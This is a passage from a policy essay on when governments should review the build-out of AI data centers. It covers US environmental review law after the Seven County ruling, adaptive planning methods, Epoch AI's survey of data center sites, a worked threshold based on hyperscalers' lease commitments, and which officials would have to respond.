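The first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, and in 2022 the Biden administration restored the requirement to consider such impacts. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, including this one. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final the following January. The council reasoned that its power to bind other agencies had come from a 1977 order by President Carter, which Trump had revoked. About 108,000 people and organizations sent comments, mostly form letters, and none changed the council's conclusion.

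The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is still in force, but each agency now follows its own procedures, and the Council on Environmental Quality has told agencies to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects in those procedures. In February 2026 the Interior Department removed more than 80% of its NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyze cumulative impacts, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

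The Supreme Court had meanwhile narrowed what judges can demand of agencies. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, studied its effects. An appeals court ruled that the board should have said more about the extra drilling and refining, since more oil was the purpose of the line. On May 29, 2025, the justices reversed that ruling 8-0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. They held that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that judges owe agencies substantial deference on such questions. Under the test quoted in the American Bar Association's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term*, an agency has to analyze separate projects together only if they are so closely related that they form a single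 project within its authority.

The Court had a reasonable argument. The board can't regulate oil wells, and the justices expected the agencies that do to review them. They also worried that long reviews had become a way to block construction. Kranz and Perls reply that the other agencies' reviews may never happen if Congress and the agencies exempt more projects. They add that most federal pollution laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time.

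For data centers, the ruling could mean that no agency assesses the combined effects of a project. A federal agency that leases land for a campus might treat the gas plant next door as a state matter, and the state's commission might consider the plant without the campus. But agencies can still choose to consider more than the ruling requires, and a future president could tell them to.

In a programmatic review, agency staff study a whole program or region and compare broad alternatives. They then write shorter reviews of the individual projects that fit within it. In 2012, the Interior Department finished a programmatic review of solar power on federal land in six southwestern states and chose 17 zones for development. Amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023 let agencies rely on such a review for five years before they have to re-evaluate it. The Energy Department's sites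 for AI data centers would be an obvious subject for a programmatic review.

The weakness of a program-wide review is that an administration can abandon it. In January 2016 the Interior Department paused most new coal leases on federal land while it examined the entire leasing program. A new secretary ended both the pause and the review in March 2017, and the department went back to considering leases one at a time.

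### Warning signs with a response attached

Environmental review mostly takes place before construction. Adaptive planning continues afterward, and planners agree in advance on what would make them change course.

In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at the research organization RAND described assumption-based planning, a method they had developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during its lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost, something they could observe if the assumption were starting to fail. They then prepare actions to keep the assumption true and others to limit the damage if it fails.

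Entergy's plan for Louisiana depends on the assumption that in the 2040s other customers will need the gas plants built for Meta. A signpost that the assumption is failing might be a forecast that demand without Meta will be too low to use them. To keep the assumption true, Entergy could look for other buyers. To limit the damage if it fails, the commission could ask for a larger reserve from Meta's payments while Meta is still under contract.

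In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a related method for water management called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure, such as a dike of a certain height, would stop being good enough. They then map the measures that could replace it and how long each would take to prepare. The trigger to start preparing a replacement has to come early enough to leave that much time.

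Ireland shows how early a government may have to act. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% to 23% in the four years after the regulator restricted connections. If no restriction could have worked faster, the government would have had to act in 2020 to keep the share below 20%. The share was then about 11%, and EirGrid did not send its warning until the following year.

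London's flood defenses are an example of adaptive planning. Under its 2012 plan for the Thames estuary, the Environment Agency tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of flood walls, and regularly reviews the plan. In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

This would be harder to do for AI. The Environment Agency both watches the indicators and manages much of the response, but nobody has both roles for data centers. Companies can also change their behavior to stay below a threshold, unlike the sea.

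### What Epoch's survey can and can't count

A trigger needs a reliable count, and the best public count of physical sites is Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers, which includes Stargate. In late November 2026, the survey covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other equipment. The sites typically use 60% to 80% of that capacity on average.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, based on a separate estimate of how many chips companies have sold. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, so the world total could be about 1.3 to 3.3 times what the survey includes. If IT power were divided in the same way as computing capacity, the world total would be 19 GW to 50 GW.

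Epoch's survey of data centers has gaps. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. Data centers under 100 MW attract less attention, so the survey has trouble tracking small steps that could add up to a lot of computing. Some local governments don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, which makes them hard to measure from above. Epoch often can't tell which AI company uses a site, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret.

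The estimates for individual sites are also rough. Epoch's analysis suggests that an estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch got 1.5 GW because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another, and it realized the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size.

A trigger based on a survey's total might go off because the survey found more existing buildings, even if nothing new had been built. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Some of the increase since then may be new construction, and some may be Epoch finding buildings that already existed. Anyone who set a trigger on the total would have to separate the two.

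Unlike Ireland's statisticians, Epoch has no legal power to demand information. A government could require developers to report each site's power, fuel, owner, main users and construction stage. Statisticians could publish the totals and keep commercially sensitive details confidential.

### One trigger worked through

The five hyperscalers' leases on unfinished buildings make a good test, because the figures are public and come out several times a year. Moody's counted $662 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters counted $1,090.5 billion in August 2026, mostly from accounts for the end of June. The total rose 65% in roughly half a year, which would be about 170% a year if that pace continued.

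Suppose a government had decided to review the build-out if these commitments doubled within a year. The review could start either when the total has doubled or when it is growing fast enough to double in a year. A total that doubles in 12 months at a steady rate grows by 41% in six months and 68% in nine. The table applies both versions of the rule, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Version of the rule | August count: 1,090.5 | Autumn count: 1,268.2 |
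|---|---|---|
| The total has doubled since the end of 2025 | Threshold 1,324, not reached | Threshold 1,324, missed by 56 |
| The total is on pace to double in a year | Threshold 936, reached | Threshold 1,113, reached |

The version based on pace would have triggered a review by August. The other version would not quite have triggered one by autumn, but the autumn total reuses Microsoft's August figure. The other four companies' leases grew by 23% between the two counts. If Microsoft's grew at the same rate, the autumn total was about $1,345 billion, above the threshold.

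The growth rate is approximate because Moody's and Reuters may have counted different things. They could have treated some types of lease differently, for example, and Oracle's financial year doesn't match the others'. If Moody's left out some leases that Reuters would have included, the pace version would still have triggered a review in August unless the missing leases came to more than $109 billion, about a sixth of Moody's total. The other version is more sensitive, because missing leases worth just 5% of that total would raise its threshold to $1,390 billion, which would probably not have been reached by autumn. A public body that collected the figures itself, with one definition and fixed dates, would avoid most of this uncertainty.

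If growth stays this fast, the pace version's alarm will never stop, and officials would soon ignore it. Each review should therefore end by setting the level that triggers the next one, such as $2 trillion.

### How triggers fail

Some triggers would go off by mistake because the same project was counted several times. A developer that needs 500 MW may ask five utilities for it and build wherever it gets power first. The requests would then add up to 2,500 MW. Utilities can discourage this by charging a deposit, and regulators can require developers to disclose similar requests, as Texas did in a 2025 law. A shared register that gives each project one number would help more, because the five utilities could see that they were all planning for the same data center.

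Counting announced sites causes similar errors, since many are late or never built. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and it seems likely to be finished. Work can still pause after that, as it did on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus in January 2025. Waiting for construction also means that Epoch can mostly see only two or three years ahead. A better approach is to record each stage separately. In July 2026, for example, Epoch listed the Stargate site in Milam County with no IT power operating and 857 MW projected. Officials need the operating figure to judge the risk of blackouts next year, and the projected figure to plan power plants for 2030.

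Companies could also change their contracts to stay below the threshold for a review. A company leasing a building for $100 million a year might report $1.5 billion if it signed for 15 years, but only $500 million if it signed for five years with two options to renew. Some hyperscalers already prefer shorter leases for business reasons, so the reported total could fall without anyone trying to avoid a review. Officials should therefore count the guarantees that often come with short leases, and compare the total with a physical measure that is harder to change by rewriting a contract.

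Developers could similarly divide a campus to stay under a size limit. Epoch's definition offers some protection, because it generally counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner.

The worst failure is a warning that officials can ignore, and even a legal duty to respond may not prevent it. Under a 2003 law, the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, must issue a warning if two consecutive annual reports project that general tax revenue will cover more than 45% of the program's costs within seven years. The president is then supposed to propose legislation. President George W. Bush did so in 2008, but Congress didn't pass his proposal. The trustees have issued many more warnings since, with little response. The law set a threshold, a deadline and a responsible official, but no penalty for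 ignoring it.

### Money, electricity, computing or time

No single measure covers all four parts of AI's course. The table compares the main candidates.

| Trigger on | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money promised | Rises years before buildings open | Depends on accounting rules and prices | Financial regulators |
| Share of electricity | Hard to hide and easy to understand | Rises late and misses power generated on site | Energy regulators |
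| Computing capacity | Closest to what AI developers can do | Coverage is poor and the best unit is disputed | National governments |
| Time needed to stop | Measures lock-in directly | Exit terms are mostly secret | Legislatures |

Each measure needs its own threshold. In Ireland, data centers' electricity use never rose by more than about a third in a year, so a rule that triggered a review when use doubled within a year would never have applied, even though their share of national demand more than quadrupled in a decade. A threshold set at a fixed share of national demand would have worked better there. Computing capacity normally doubles within a year, so the same rule would trigger a review every year.

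Computing capacity is also hard to define. According to Epoch AI, shipments of one type of chip supplied by Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. An official who counted chips would have seen much less growth than one who measured what AI systems could do with them.

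The time needed to stop is the best measure of whether a country still has a choice. One version is how long payments would take to fall by half if companies signed nothing new. Outsiders can't work this out without the contracts' exit terms, but one rough substitute is the share of a company's purchase commitments due within a year. Alphabet's share fell from about 25% at the end of June to about 23% three months later. This suggests that its obligations are getting slightly longer, though a change in how it counts some contracts may explain part of the fall.

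### Who would have to answer

Whoever keeps the count doesn't have to make the decision. Statisticians can publish an independent total, but they can't choose how much electricity a country should use. The duty to respond should fall on somebody who can change the total, or at least refer the question to a body that can.

In Louisiana, the Public Service Commission, which approves utilities' new power plants, could require itself to open a review whenever contracts with large new customers passed, say, 10% of a utility's peak demand. In Ireland, the regulator has left the number of data centers to the government, so the duty to open a review would have to fall on a minister.

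Central banks could respond to a trigger on debt, but they would address only part of the problem. The Bank of England might conclude that lenders could survive a crash in AI investment, but that would not show whether the gas plants were a good idea. Bolden suggests keeping local authority but placing it within regional and national frameworks for assessing projects at the scale of their consequences. A county would then still decide where a data center could go, but a larger body would have to consider how many the region could supply.

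Only Congress could create a lasting national duty, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders. Congress could tell the Energy Information Administration, which already collects data from power companies, to count data centers. It could also require the energy secretary to respond publicly when the total reached a set level.

The strongest objection is that reviews cause delay. Developers lose money while they wait, opponents get another chance to sue, and a country that pauses may fall behind its rivals. But a trigger for a review doesn't have to stop construction. In Britain, when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. The Bank decides how to respond and carries on setting interest rates.

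An energy secretary could write to Congress in the same way, giving the current total, a forecast, the cost of stopping and a recommendation. If the secretary recommended continuing to build, and Congress debated it and agreed, the country would have chosen that course openly.
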